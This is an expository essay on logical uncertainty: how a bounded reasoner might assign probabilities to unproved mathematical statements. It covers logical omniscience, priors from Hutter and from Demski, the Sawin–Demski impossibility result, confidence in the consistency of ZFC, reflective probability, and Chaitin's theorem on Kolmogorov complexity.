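# How a bounded reasoner can acquire probabilistic rules of inference about mathematical and logical facts

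## Why a theorem prover has no probabilities to offer

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already believes but that one has not worked out. For example, the definition of pi determines all its decimal digits, and short programs can print them in order, but nobody knows the digit in place 10^100. With every known method, the number of steps needed to find a digit of pi grows at least in proportion to the digit's position. A machine that performed 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, would need about 10^82 seconds to find this digit, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

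Most people would say that this digit has a 1 in 10 chance of being a 7. That answer seems right, and accepting an even bet on a 7 would seem to be a mistake. It is harder to say what makes the answer right, because the digit is not random and nobody arrived at 1 in 10 by proving anything about place 10^100.

Uncertainty about a coin toss is different, as *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) explains. Suppose someone knows which program a computer is running but does not know its input, because an unseen coin toss chose it. They cannot work out how the coin fell just by thinking. If they know both the program and the input, they can in principle work out the output by thought alone. Similarly, a reasoner could move from 10% to nearly 0% or nearly 100% on the digit of pi without observing anything new about the world. But a bounded reasoner, human or machine, has limited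 computing time and has to act before that thinking is done. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of obstacles to describing agents that are part of the world they reason about, still listed combining logic with probability as an open problem.

### What proof search returns

Mathematical knowledge normally comes from proof. An axiom is a statement adopted as a starting point, and a theorem is a statement that can be derived from the axioms by fixed rules of inference. The two sets of axioms that matter most here are Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set for the natural numbers, and ZFC, the standard set for set theory, in which nearly all of ordinary mathematics can be carried out. A theorem prover is a program that searches for derivations from such axioms.

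A theorem prover applies sound rules, which means that whenever the premises are true, so is the conclusion. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023) writes that a formal proof puts a statement beyond any doubt, unless one takes the drastic step of doubting some very basic axioms or some very simple rules of deduction. He also points out that the proofs in research articles are typically closer to blueprints than to formal proofs, detailed enough to convince experts that a formal proof exists. So mathematicians rely on some judgement even when they say that they have a proof.

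Given a statement, a theorem prover may find a proof or a refutation. Otherwise it keeps running, which can happen for very different reasons. In the case of the digit of pi, a proof exists, since the computation written out line by line is a proof in PA, but it is too long to reach by any known method.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is by contrast a universal statement, a claim that every natural number passes some mechanical check. A long enough search would find a counterexample if there is one, and a single counterexample would refute the conjecture. But if the conjecture is true, no amount of checking will establish it, and nobody knows whether a proof exists.

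A third kind of case is the claim that a set of axioms is consistent, meaning that no contradiction can be derived from them. This too is a universal statement, and candidate derivations can be checked one by one. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if PA is consistent, PA cannot prove its own consistency, so a search for such a proof in PA would run forever.

The user cannot tell these cases apart. The program is still running after an hour, or a century, and it has given no output that distinguishes a statement that deserves a probability of 10% from one that deserves 99%.

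### How to judge a rule that can be wrong

A heuristic rule assigns a probability to a statement without proving or disproving it, and further argument may overturn that probability. For example, one such rule gives each possible value of an uncomputed digit of pi a probability of 1 in 10, though nobody has even proved that 7s make up a tenth of pi's digits in the long run. Lacking a proof does not by itself make such a belief weak. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel*, mathematicians seem to have a fully convincing heuristic explanation for many statements they have not proved.

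We can't judge a rule of this sort by soundness, because the value of one digit doesn't make the 10% true or false. We have to check many answers together. A source of probabilities is calibrated if the statements it gives probability p are true about a fraction p of the time. People have computed trillions of digits of pi, and about a tenth of them are 7s, so the rule is calibrated on those digits.

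Calibration is a weak test, however. A person who computes each digit and then assigns 0 or 1 is also calibrated, and obviously knows more. A scoring rule registers the difference by charging a penalty for each answer. The best-known one takes the squared error, (p − x)², where p is the probability assigned and x is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Take the statement "this digit is a 7" over a long run of digits of which exactly a tenth are 7s:

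- Always answering 1/10 costs, on average, 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.
- Always answering 1/2 costs, on average, 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.5² = 0.25.

The person who computes every digit has a penalty of zero. In general, if a fraction q of the statements are true and someone gives all of them the same probability p, the average penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when p equals q, so the best single probability is the true frequency. The second term, q(1 − q), remains because the person can't tell the true statements from the false ones.

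The squaring matters because if the penalty were the plain distance between p and x, the average penalty would be 0.18 for answering 1/10 and only 0.10 for answering 0. A person would then get a lower penalty by declaring every 7 impossible.

We can't apply any of this directly to the digit at place 10^100, because we have no known answer to score a prediction against. The record comes from digits we can compute, and applying it to digits we can't assumes that they behave the same way. That assumption is an inductive step about mathematics, and someone has to choose the reference class, the set of cases whose frequency sets the probability of this one.

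### Logical omniscience

Ordinary probability theory, applied to statements of arithmetic instead of coin tosses, would require only that probabilities be consistent, not that they be accurate. Subjective probabilities can be anything so long as they are consistent with each other, as the blogger amacfie (2017) puts it in *What's the probability of the Riemann Hypothesis?*

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* begins with the usual three axioms of probability. Every probability lies between 0 and 1. Every tautology, a statement true by logic alone, has probability 1. When two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. A coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences obeys these axioms and gives every theorem probability 1.

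That last requirement is where the trouble lies, and it follows from the laws as soon as one is certain of the axioms of arithmetic. Suppose that A implies B. Then B holds in just two separate cases: either A is true, or B is true and A is not. By the addition law,

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A).

If A implies B, then P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), so P(A) is at most P(B). Suppose that the 10^100th digit of pi is 8, and let B be the statement that it is. Some finite list of Peano arithmetic's axioms implies B, and we can let A be the conjunction of those axioms. Anyone who gives A probability 1 must then give B probability 1, and every other value of the digit probability 0, even though nobody has found the proof. Coherence therefore requires logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner gives probability 1 to everything that follows from its beliefs.

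Doubting the axioms does not help. Someone who gives PA's axioms only 99% must still give the correct digit at least 99%.

A reasoner also cannot keep the laws of probability and make a small exception for the digit. If the digit is an 8, then "the digit is a 7" contradicts the axioms, so together with them it implies every statement, including 0 = 1. The laws require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a reasoner who is certain of the axioms and gives 10% to the 7 must give at least 10% to 0 = 1.

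A small example shows what the theory leaves out. Suppose a pupil is asked whether 221 is prime and knows that 7 of the 50 numbers from 200 to 249 are prime. A sensible first estimate of the probability is 14%. The pupil then notices that 221 is odd. All seven primes are among the 25 odd numbers, so the probability rises to 28%. Finding that 221 is not divisible by 3 leaves 16 candidates and raises it to 44%. Finding that 221 is not divisible by 5, 7 or 11 raises it to 58%, then 70%, then 78%. Then the pupil tries 13 and finds that 221 = 13 × 17, so the probability drops to 0.

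Every step before the last was reasonable but led away from the truth. A coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms gives 221 probability 0 of being prime from the start and is already certain of each test result.

A reasoner with coherent probabilities cannot learn anything from a new theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues recall hearing that Olivier Ramaré had proved in 1995 that every even number is the sum of at most six primes. They were tempted to raise their confidence in Goldbach's conjecture, and wondered by how much. The usual way to update on the theorem is to divide the probability that both the conjecture and the theorem hold by the probability of the theorem. A coherent assignment already gave the theorem probability 1, so the update leaves the probability of Goldbach's conjecture unchanged.

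Garrabrant and colleagues cite early work by the statistician I. J. Good (1950) and the philosopher Ian Hacking (1967) on weakening probability theory to allow for limits on deduction. As they describe it, Hacking's remedy requires P(A) to be at most P(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B. This avoids the absurd result about 0 = 1 until the reasoner finds the refutation of the 7, and it lets a probability change when a proof is found. But the remedy permits a probability of 10% for the 7 without requiring it, and would also permit 60%.

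The same gap appears where coherence leaves room for doubt. If PA is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes its own consistency claim, and a coherent assignment that is certain of PA's axioms may give that claim any probability. The philosophical paper *Probable Probabilities* calls it a beginner's mistake to think that a few known probabilities, together with the laws of probability, will determine many others. They usually yield only bounds. If two statements each have probability 1/2, the probability that both are true may be anything from 0 to 1/2, and the laws do not favour 1/4. So besides requiring far too much of a bounded reasoner when a proof exists, the laws give it almost no guidance when none does.

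### Where the numbers could come from

Paul Christiano discussed how a reasoner acquires a heuristic rule in the first place in *Where does uncertainty come from?*, an April 2011 post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He suggested that one can adopt a probabilistic belief as an axiom, such as a 99% probability that ZFC is consistent. One can also derive probabilistic beliefs from exact knowledge. For example, a string of bits chosen at random probably has no description much shorter than itself.

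A commenter liked the idea of attaching probabilities to axioms but thought it left open the main question of what probability to give a new mathematical statement when one can see neither a proof nor a refutation of it from the axioms. The commenter said they had thought about this at length without success, and doubted that facts about random strings would help, since the statement was not picked at random. Another reader proposed starting at 50% and adjusting for the form of the statement. The commenter replied that this amounted to saying 50% or else using some clever algorithm.

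The objection is a good one. A list of weighted axioms gives no information about the 10^100th digit of pi unless the digit is on the list or some rule connects it to something that is. Applying an exact theorem about a collection of statements to a single member requires an argument that the member is typical. Both suggestions can supply a starting point, but it is difficult to get from there to a particular statement.

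A bounded reasoner can stipulate weighted axioms or derive probabilities from exact counting theorems. It can also use a default when proof search stops, update on cases it has checked, or learn from past answers how often statements of a given kind are true. Another option is to estimate a quantity from an incomplete argument by presuming independence where nobody has shown a connection. The Alignment Research Center works on heuristic estimators, and its *Research update* is about procedures that estimate mathematical quantities from arguments.

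## Giving probabilities to axioms and consistency claims

Mathematicians already accept axioms without proof, and accepting a probability without proof is a small further step. In an example from Christiano's 2011 post, a reasoner could assign probability 1 to the axioms of PA, 99% to the consistency of ZFC, 95% to the Riemann hypothesis (RH), and 90% to the claim that ZFC proves RH. RH is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, and it has many consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Probabilities like these are useful only if they also restrict the probabilities of other statements.

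### How doubt adds up along a proof

Suppose that several premises together imply a conclusion. If the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false too. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being false, so

P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − [P(premise 1 is false) + … + P(premise n is false)].

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) proves the laws behind these steps for higher-order logic, a formal language that can express ordinary mathematics fairly directly.

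To apply the bound to RH, we need to know that RH is equivalent to a universal statement. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that RH is true exactly if, for every positive whole number n, the divisors of n add up to at most H + e^H log H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.3. If RH is false, the divisors of some n add up to more than the limit for that n, and a finite calculation would reveal it.

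Suppose ZFC proves RH but RH is false. Then some n exceeds its limit, and the calculation for that n, written out in full, is a proof in ZFC that RH is false. ZFC would then prove both RH and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent and proves RH, then RH is true. These two premises have a 1% and a 10% chance of being false, so RH must have a probability of at least 89%. Christiano's 95% meets this bound, but someone who gave RH 80% would have to change one of the three probabilities.

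If someone then finds a proof of RH in ZFC, the lower bound on the probability of RH rises to slightly less than 0.99. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including RH, so the 1% chance that ZFC is inconsistent is part of the 90% chance that ZFC proves RH. After the discovery, the probability that ZFC is inconsistent is 0.01/0.90, or about 1.1%, and the probability of RH is at least 0.89/0.90, or about 0.989. Finding a proof that one was not sure existed is therefore very weak evidence that ZFC is inconsistent.

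The three statements can be true or false in eight combinations, of which three are impossible. The other five must have these probabilities, where x is some number from 0 to 0.01:

| ZFC is consistent | ZFC proves RH | RH is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.89 |
| no | yes | yes | x |
| no | yes | no | 0.01 − x |
| yes | no | yes | 0.06 − x |
| yes | no | no | 0.04 + x |

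Anyone who holds the three beliefs is also committed to the claim that if ZFC does not prove RH, then RH has a probability between 50% and 60%.

If ZFC does prove RH, a coherent reasoner who is certain of PA would have to raise the 90% to 100%. But a bounded reasoner can still use the bound by applying it only to the implications it has found, as in Hacking's remedy.

The bound gets weak quickly. Ten premises at 99% each guarantee a conclusion at least 90%, and a hundred premises guarantee nothing. This worst case occurs when no two premises can be false together. If the hundred premises were independent, the conclusion would have a probability of at least about 37%, and if they could only be true or false together, at least 99%. PA has infinitely many axioms because it has a separate induction axiom for every property its language can express. Most people's doubts about induction concern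 all of these axioms at once, so it makes more sense to give one probability to the whole list.

### Extending the numbers to every sentence

Hutter and colleagues ask what probabilities all other sentences should get when some sentences already have them. They first check whether the given probabilities are compatible, using the same calculation as in the table. This means listing every combination of true and false, giving the impossible combinations probability 0, and looking for probabilities for the rest that sum to 1 and match the given ones. A set of n sentences has 2^n combinations, so fifty sentences would need a table with about 10^15 rows.

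There are usually many solutions, as with the range of values for x. Hutter and colleagues choose the one that differs least from a prior, the assignment the reasoner had before taking account of the given numbers. They measure the difference by relative entropy, the sum of p log(p/q) over all the rows, where p is a row's new probability and q is its prior probability. If the prior gives the five possible rows of the table equal weight, the chosen solution has x at about 0.0055. RH then has a probability of about 55% if ZFC does not prove it, and finding a proof would raise its probability to about 99.5%. A different prior would give a different x, so the method needs a good prior.

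They want the prior to have two properties. It should not give probability 0 to anything that could be true, because no evidence can raise a probability of 0. It should also satisfy a condition that the logician Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964:

P(every number passes) = the limit, as n grows, of P(the first n numbers all pass).

With both properties, examples can confirm a general claim. Suppose a prior gives 10% to the claim that all ravens are black, 20% to the claim that the first ten are, and 11% to the claim that the first thousand are. After ten black ravens, the general claim has a probability of 0.10/0.20, or 50%. After a thousand, it has a probability of 0.10/0.11, or 91%. As the number of ravens grows, the Gaifman condition makes the denominator approach 0.10, so the probability approaches 1. Hutter and colleagues contrast this with a prior that treats each raven as a separate coin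 toss. However many black ravens the reasoner has seen, that prior gives the next one a 50% chance of being black and makes it certain that a raven of another colour exists.

The two properties partly conflict. Suppose ZFC is consistent. PA cannot prove this, so the sentence "ZFC is inconsistent" does not contradict PA. But PA and that sentence can be true together only in a structure with extra elements beyond the ordinary natural numbers, one of which encodes a derivation of a contradiction from ZFC. The Gaifman condition excludes such structures. Hutter and colleagues therefore guarantee a positive probability only to sentences that are true in some structure in which enough of the objects have names in the language.

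The Gaifman condition rules out uncertainty about arithmetic for a reasoner who is certain of PA and whose language names only the ordinary numbers. If ZFC is consistent, PA proves of each ZFC derivation that it does not end in a contradiction. The reasoner gives probability 1 to any finite number of these facts together, so the Gaifman condition requires probability 1 for the claim that ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is inconsistent, PA proves that too, and the claim gets probability 0. Either way, the reasoner cannot give it 99%. Repeating the argument for more complicated statements shows that every true statement of arithmetic gets probability 1 and every false one gets 0. Only one row of the table would remain, and finding out which one would settle RH.

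Hutter and colleagues prove that a prior with both properties exists by listing every sentence that is true in at least one suitable structure. For the i-th sentence on the list, they pick one such structure and give it weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6 and so on, and add up to 1. The probability of any sentence is the total weight of the chosen structures in which it is true. No program can carry this out, because no procedure can decide which sentences belong on the list. Hutter and colleagues describe a reasoning agent that uses the theory, call it fictitious for this reason, and leave open how to approximate it.

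### Drawing a theory at random

Abram Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, builds a prior differently, in a way that allows doubt about consistency. He uses an imaginary machine that writes random sentences, choosing each symbol with a fixed probability, so that short sentences come up more often than long ones. The machine keeps each sentence that doesn't contradict those it has already kept, and it continues forever. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the machine ever keeps it.

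These probabilities are coherent. The machine never keeps a logically refutable sentence, so such a sentence has probability 0. A theorem cannot contradict anything the machine has kept, so the machine keeps it when it comes up, as it eventually must, and it has probability 1. For any other sentence, the machine eventually keeps either the sentence or its negation and never both, so their probabilities add up to 1. A reasoner who accepts PA can start the machine with PA's axioms already in place. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a variant that draws random programs instead of random sentences, which helps because one short program can print an endless list of axioms.

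If ZFC is consistent, PA neither proves nor refutes the claim that it is, so a machine that starts from PA may keep either the claim or its negation. The claim therefore has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, but the exact value depends on how the machine chooses symbols. The negation of a sentence is one symbol longer than the sentence, so the machine writes the negation less often, but few people would accept that as a reason to trust ZFC.

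A computer cannot run this process exactly, because no procedure can always tell whether a list of sentences is consistent. According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, the exact process requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program ever stops. Demski gives an approximation. To estimate the probability of a sentence A, the program draws sentences in each round until it has kept A or its negation. In round t, it spends t steps looking for a contradiction after each new sentence, and drops the sentence if it finds one. The estimate is the fraction of rounds that end with A. Early rounds often miss contradictions, but the chance of missing one shrinks as t grows, and Demski proves that the estimate converges to the exact probability.

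The approximation behaves somewhat like a bounded reasoner. If the proof of a general claim is too long to find in the time allowed, the program treats the claim as it would an unprovable one, and the claim's probability depends on how well it fits the evidence. Demski expects this probability to rise as more instances turn out true, though he says making this precise would take further assumptions. He concedes that even under the exact prior the probability does not go to 1 as instances accumulate. The machine may keep the sentence "some number fails" early on and still keep "1 passes", "2 passes" and so on forever, because no finite number of passes contradicts it.

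Learning a proof can also change the probability of an axiom. When a reasoner learns that A implies B, it rules out the case in which A is true and B is false, which tends to lower the probability of A and raise that of B. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* gives the example of the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size, and learning this may make someone less confident in the axiom.

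A person who chooses which proofs to show could exploit this. Suppose A and ten unrelated statements each start at 50%. If the reasoner learns that A implies all ten, the probability of A falls to 1 in 1,025, even though the reasoner has seen no evidence that any of the ten is false. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior and an updating method by Sam Eisenstat that avoid this problem and still converge to a coherent assignment of probabilities. His version of Demski's machine rejects only contradictions that depend on words like "and", "or" and "not", and a computer can always detect these.

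### What every computable approximation gets wrong

Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that a computable method for assigning probabilities cannot have several desirable properties at once. Suppose a program keeps revising its probabilities, each one converges, and the limits are coherent. Suppose also that the probability of every true universal statement converges to 1, which seems reasonable after endlessly many successful checks. Then the program must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some true statements of the form "for every n there is an m such that …", which logicians call Π2 statements. The twin prime conjecture is a Π2 statement, since it says that for every n there is a pair of primes above n that differ by 2. Sawin and Demski's result came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New report* (2014) gives the abstract.

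If a Π2 statement is false, then for some n, no m will do. That fact is a true universal statement, so its probability converges to 1, and the probability of the Π2 statement converges to 0. If every true Π2 statement had a limiting probability of at least 1%, we could sort true from false by guessing "true" whenever the current probability is above 0.5%. Our guess for each statement would eventually settle on the right answer, though we might never know when it had settled. But no program can do this for all Π2 statements, by a standard theorem of computability theory. So some true ones must have limiting probabilities below 1%, and the same argument works for any other positive threshold.

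Anyone designing such a method has to accept one of two errors. Demski's prior gives some true universal statements, including true consistency claims, probability below 1. A method that learns all the true universal statements will end up giving some true Π2 statements probability near 0. The Gaifman condition would give true statements of both kinds probability 1, so no program can converge to a coherent assignment that satisfies this condition and gives the axioms of PA probability 1.

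### Where a number for consistency could come from

None of these priors gives a good reason for Christiano's 99%. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Such a proof would be worthless anyway, since an inconsistent ZFC proves every statement, including its own consistency.

A stronger theory can prove that ZFC is consistent. One such theory is ZFC plus the axiom that there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinity so large that the sets below it satisfy all of ZFC's axioms. But any contradiction in ZFC is also a contradiction in the stronger theory, so nobody should be more confident in the stronger theory than in ZFC. The proof mainly helps people who already have some other reason to believe in inaccessible cardinals.

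The case for PA's consistency is stronger. Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 using simple finite reasoning and one principle of induction that goes beyond PA. His assumptions are stronger than PA in one respect and weaker in others, so someone could find them easier to accept than PA. PA also has an obvious model, the natural numbers. A model is a structure in which all the axioms are true, and no contradiction can follow from axioms that are all true of some structure.

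For ZFC, the corresponding picture starts with a simple set and repeatedly forms the set of all subsets, through infinitely many stages. Some people find this picture convincing enough. In *Is ZFC consistent?*, a message to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Steiner (2003) reports that Gödel thought the consistency of ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) was settled by his direct intuition that its axioms were true. Another message with the same heading lists possible grounds for belief, including a demonstration that ZFC just carries familiar facts about finite sets over to infinite ones, and the distinct comfort experienced logicians feel when they contemplate it. This comfort may reflect real understanding, but it's hard to convert into a probability.

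The long absence of known contradictions is easier to quantify. Let m be the chance that a contradiction in ZFC, if there were one, would have gone unnoticed until now. Someone who would otherwise have given ZFC's consistency a probability of 50% should now give it 1/(1 + m). If m is 1/4, that probability is 80%. It reaches 99% when m is about 1%.

History gives some reason to think that m is small. Bertrand Russell found the contradiction in Gottlob Frege's system in 1902 at the latest, nine years after the first volume appeared. Logicians found contradictions in Alonzo Church's 1932 logic after three years and in the system W. V. Quine published in 1940 after about two. ZFC has existed in roughly its present form for about a century, and no one has found a contradiction in it. But this comparison includes only contradictions that people found, and a theory whose shortest contradiction is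 a billion pages long would look consistent for a very long time. Most published mathematics also uses only a small part of ZFC's strength, so the number of theorems without a contradiction overstates how thoroughly people have tested the rest. The most relevant evidence comes from set theorists, who use the strongest axioms and are a much smaller group.

The probability that a theory is consistent also depends on how hard people have looked for a contradiction. In 1997 a member of the same mailing list considered it quite possible that ZFC is inconsistent. Shipman (1997), in *Inconsistency*, replied that anyone with a strong intuition that it is would presumably spend a lot of time trying to prove it. He also asked where the doubts began, since someone can accept a few rounds of forming all subsets and distrust the rest. In 2011 the mathematician Edward Nelson announced a proof that even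 PA is inconsistent. Terence Tao and others found an error, and Nelson withdrew the claim within days.

Weaver (2009), in *Arithmetical soundness of ZFC*, agreed that ZFC is probably consistent but said that he could not assign a probability to it. He also doubted that ZFC is arithmetically sound, meaning that everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. A consistent theory can still prove false things. For example, if PA is consistent, then adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to it produces another consistent theory.

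The difference between consistency and soundness does not matter for RH, because a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove a false universal statement. It would matter for a proof of the twin prime conjecture, which is a Π2 statement, because ZFC might prove a false Π2 statement if it is consistent but unsound. Someone with Weaver's doubts would therefore want to know which axioms the proof used.

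Weaver argued that soundness is rare among possible sets of axioms, and that we have no particular reason to think ZFC is sound. A reply in the *Arithmetical soundness of ZFC* thread objected that this rarity does not make ZFC probably unsound, because ZFC is structured and nobody drew it at random. The dispute is about whether to compare ZFC with random axiom systems, which makes it look untrustworthy, or with systems that mathematicians have used for a century without trouble, which makes it look reliable. The second reference class seems more relevant to judging consistency because it uses more of what we know about ZFC, but it contains too few systems to distinguish a 99% probability from 95%.

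### Beliefs about one's own probabilities

Christiano's list also included a 50% probability that the results of his own inference algorithm are well calibrated. A reasoner with this belief must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and statements that refer to themselves can cause paradoxes. Alfred Tarski showed in 1936 that an expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate, a phrase that applies to exactly the true sentences of that language. If it did, we could use it to write the sentence "This sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it were not true.

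Something similar happens with probabilities. Let G be the sentence "the reasoner gives G a probability below 30%". If the reasoner always knows its own probabilities exactly, it cannot consistently give G any probability. If it gives G less than 30%, it is certain that it does so, which makes it certain of G, so it must give G 100%. If it gives G 30% or more, it is certain of that, which makes it certain that G is false, so it must give G 0%.

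MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) introduces a way out by Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They require only that the reasoner know its probabilities to any desired precision:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Here φ is any sentence of the language, including sentences about P, and a and b are any fractions. The reasoner can then give G a probability of exactly 30%. It is certain that this probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, and within any narrower range around 30%. But it gives only a 30% chance that the probability is below 30%. This is a small loss in practice, since programmers do not usually rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers either.

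Roughly, the proof that such an assignment exists pairs each coherent assignment P with a collection of coherent assignments, those certain of every true statement that places one of P's probabilities strictly between two fractions. If P belongs to its own collection, it satisfies the principle. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own collection, provided that the collections vary with P in a suitably continuous way. The principle uses ranges that exclude their endpoints to meet this condition, because a probability strictly between a and b stays there after a small enough change in P.

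The theorem gives no procedure for finding the assignment, and because the assignment is coherent, it is logically omniscient like the others. A reasoner can also know its own probabilities without knowing whether they are any good. It could know very precisely that it gives 60% to each digit of pi being a 7 and still be badly calibrated, so the principle does not justify Christiano's 50%.

*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* avoids the paradox in another way. It argues that self-knowledge should be stated using truth: if it is true that the reasoner gives φ at least some probability p, then the reasoner is certain that it does. The proposal follows the philosopher Saul Kripke, who let paradoxical sentences be undefined, meaning neither true nor false, so a principle about true sentences need not apply to them. Christiano and his co-authors found solutions of this type unsatisfying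 because the language has no way to test whether a sentence is undefined, and many ordinary claims about self-reference become undefined too.

### Whether to doubt the axioms at all

Some people object that this addresses the wrong problem. They argue that someone who wonders about a digit of pi is not wondering whether PA is true, so we should take the axioms as given and look for probabilities conditional on them.

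The reply is that a rational reasoner should have a degree of belief in every proposition, including the axioms. Nobody can actually be certain of the axioms, so treating them as certain is an error that carries over to everything we derive from them. But applied consistently, this reply requires us to assign probabilities to the rules of logic and probability too, using those same rules. It is also much less clear what would count as evidence about these rules than about a mathematical conjecture. A conjecture gains support when its consequences turn out to be true, or when someone proves a similar theorem, and both kinds of support take logic for granted.

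The objection seems right for the digit of pi, because any reasonable doubt about PA is tiny compared with our ignorance of the digit, and including it would not help us choose between 10% and 60%. Consistency claims are harder to set aside, because the claim that ZFC is consistent is itself an arithmetical statement about which derivations exist. Even someone who takes PA as given needs a probability for it.

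## What exact counting theorems license one to believe

Unlike the 99% probability for the consistency of ZFC, some probabilities about mathematics can be proved correct, because they come from counting. For example, the pupil's first estimate of 14% for 221 is exactly right for a number drawn at random from 200 to 249. When a collection is too large to check case by case, a theorem sometimes gives the count or a bound on it. A bounded reasoner can then be almost certain of something it has not worked out, provided the case was chosen at random.

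### Most strings have no short description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written C(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that takes no input, prints x and stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas the results of a million coin tosses usually have no program much shorter than the list itself. C(x) depends on the programming language, but in some languages the shortest program for any string is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any given other language, because a program can begin with an interpreter for that other language.

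To see that most strings have high complexity, we only need to count programs. There are 2^k strings of k bits, so the number of programs shorter than m bits is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(m−1) = 2^m − 1.

There are fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n − c bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than 2^(n−c) strings have complexity below n − c. Since there are 2^n strings of n bits, the fraction of them with complexity below n − c is less than 2^(n−c)/2^n = 2^−c.

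If someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times, the probability that the resulting string has complexity below 980 is less than 2^−20, or about one in a million. This bound depends only on the gap between the string's length and the complexity threshold, here c = 20, so it also applies to the probability that a million tosses give a string of complexity below 999,980. The only non-mathematical assumption is that the coin is fair and the tosses are independent.

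### Why PA cannot confirm it

It is easy to prove that a string has low complexity by running a short program that prints it. Proving high complexity requires showing that no program up to a certain length ever prints the string, however long it runs. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1971 that if PA is consistent, there is a constant L such that PA does not prove "C(x) > L" for any string x.

The proof uses a program that lists the theorems of PA until it finds one of the form "C(x) > k", and then prints that x. The program consists of fixed instructions plus the number k, which takes about log₂ k bits. Suppose the instructions take 10,000 bits and k is 20,000, so the whole program has about 10,015 bits. If PA proved "C(x) > 20,000" for some string x, the program would find such a theorem and print its string, which would therefore have complexity of at most about 10,015. A record of the program's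 run could be turned into a PA proof of this bound, so PA would prove both the theorem and its negation. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove "C(x) > 20,000" for any x.

This resembles Berry's paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described in fewer than twenty words", a twelve-word phrase that seems to describe that number. Chaitin's argument avoids the paradox because it uses programs instead of the vague idea of a description, and is only about what PA proves.

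Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013) sketch another proof in *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*. Here is a simple version. By a standard trick, a program P can refer to its own text. Let P list the theorems of PA until it finds one of the form "P does not print x", and then print x. If PA is consistent, P never finds such a theorem, because printing x would refute it. So P runs forever, yet PA cannot rule out any string as its output. PA therefore cannot prove, for any string, that its complexity exceeds the length of P.

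The string of a million coin tosses has complexity at least 999,980 with probability above 99.9999%. But if Chaitin's constant for PA is 20,000, PA can never prove that the string's complexity is that high. A stronger consistent theory, such as ZFC, has the same limitation with its own constant.

Chaitin concluded more broadly from his theorem that axioms cannot prove a theorem containing more information than the axioms themselves contain. Salehi reviews the objections to this principle in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023). PA proves "N + 1 = 1 + N" for every number N, including numbers with a million random digits, so many of its theorems are more complex than its axioms. Michiel van Lambalgen also pointed out that infinitely many ever stronger theories share the same constant in Chaitin's theorem. A statement's own complexity is therefore no reason to think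 that PA cannot prove it. Chaitin's theorem covers only statements asserting that a particular string is complex.

### Adding coin tosses to the axioms

A statement that is almost certainly true but unprovable in PA seems a good candidate for a new axiom. In a 2006 talk, Alexander Shen asked whether such axioms would prove anything interesting, and Richard Lipton asked much the same in a 2011 blog post. Shen gave a short answer in *Are Random Axioms Useful?* (2011), and Bienvenu and colleagues developed that answer into a fuller theory.

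The reasoner starts with the axioms of PA and a budget ε, the largest probability of error it is willing to neglect. Before each draw, it must prove that at most a fraction δ of the members of some finite set lack a certain property. It then draws a member at random, adds the axiom that this member has the property, and subtracts δ from its budget. With a budget of 1 in 1,000, it could add about a thousand axioms about coin tosses with δ = 2^−20 for each. It may choose each step based on earlier draws.

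The procedure is sound in the sense that, if the axioms of PA are true, the probability that any false statement ever enters the theory is at most ε. For a list of draws fixed in advance, we can prove this by adding up the error rates, as with the doubtful premises of a proof. When later draws depend on earlier ones, there is no single list, so the proof works backwards from the last draw. Suppose the remaining budget is b and the next draw uses δ of it. The draw yields a false axiom with probability at most δ. If it does not, the probability of a later error is at most b − δ, the budget still left. The total probability of error is therefore at most δ + (1 − δ)(b − δ), which is never more than b.

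By Chaitin's theorem, PA can almost never prove the new axioms about long strings, so adding them gives the reasoner a stronger theory. But the added strength does not help prove any statement the reasoner chose beforehand. If a procedure with budget ε proves a fixed statement φ with probability greater than ε, then PA already proves φ, a result Bienvenu and colleagues call conservation.

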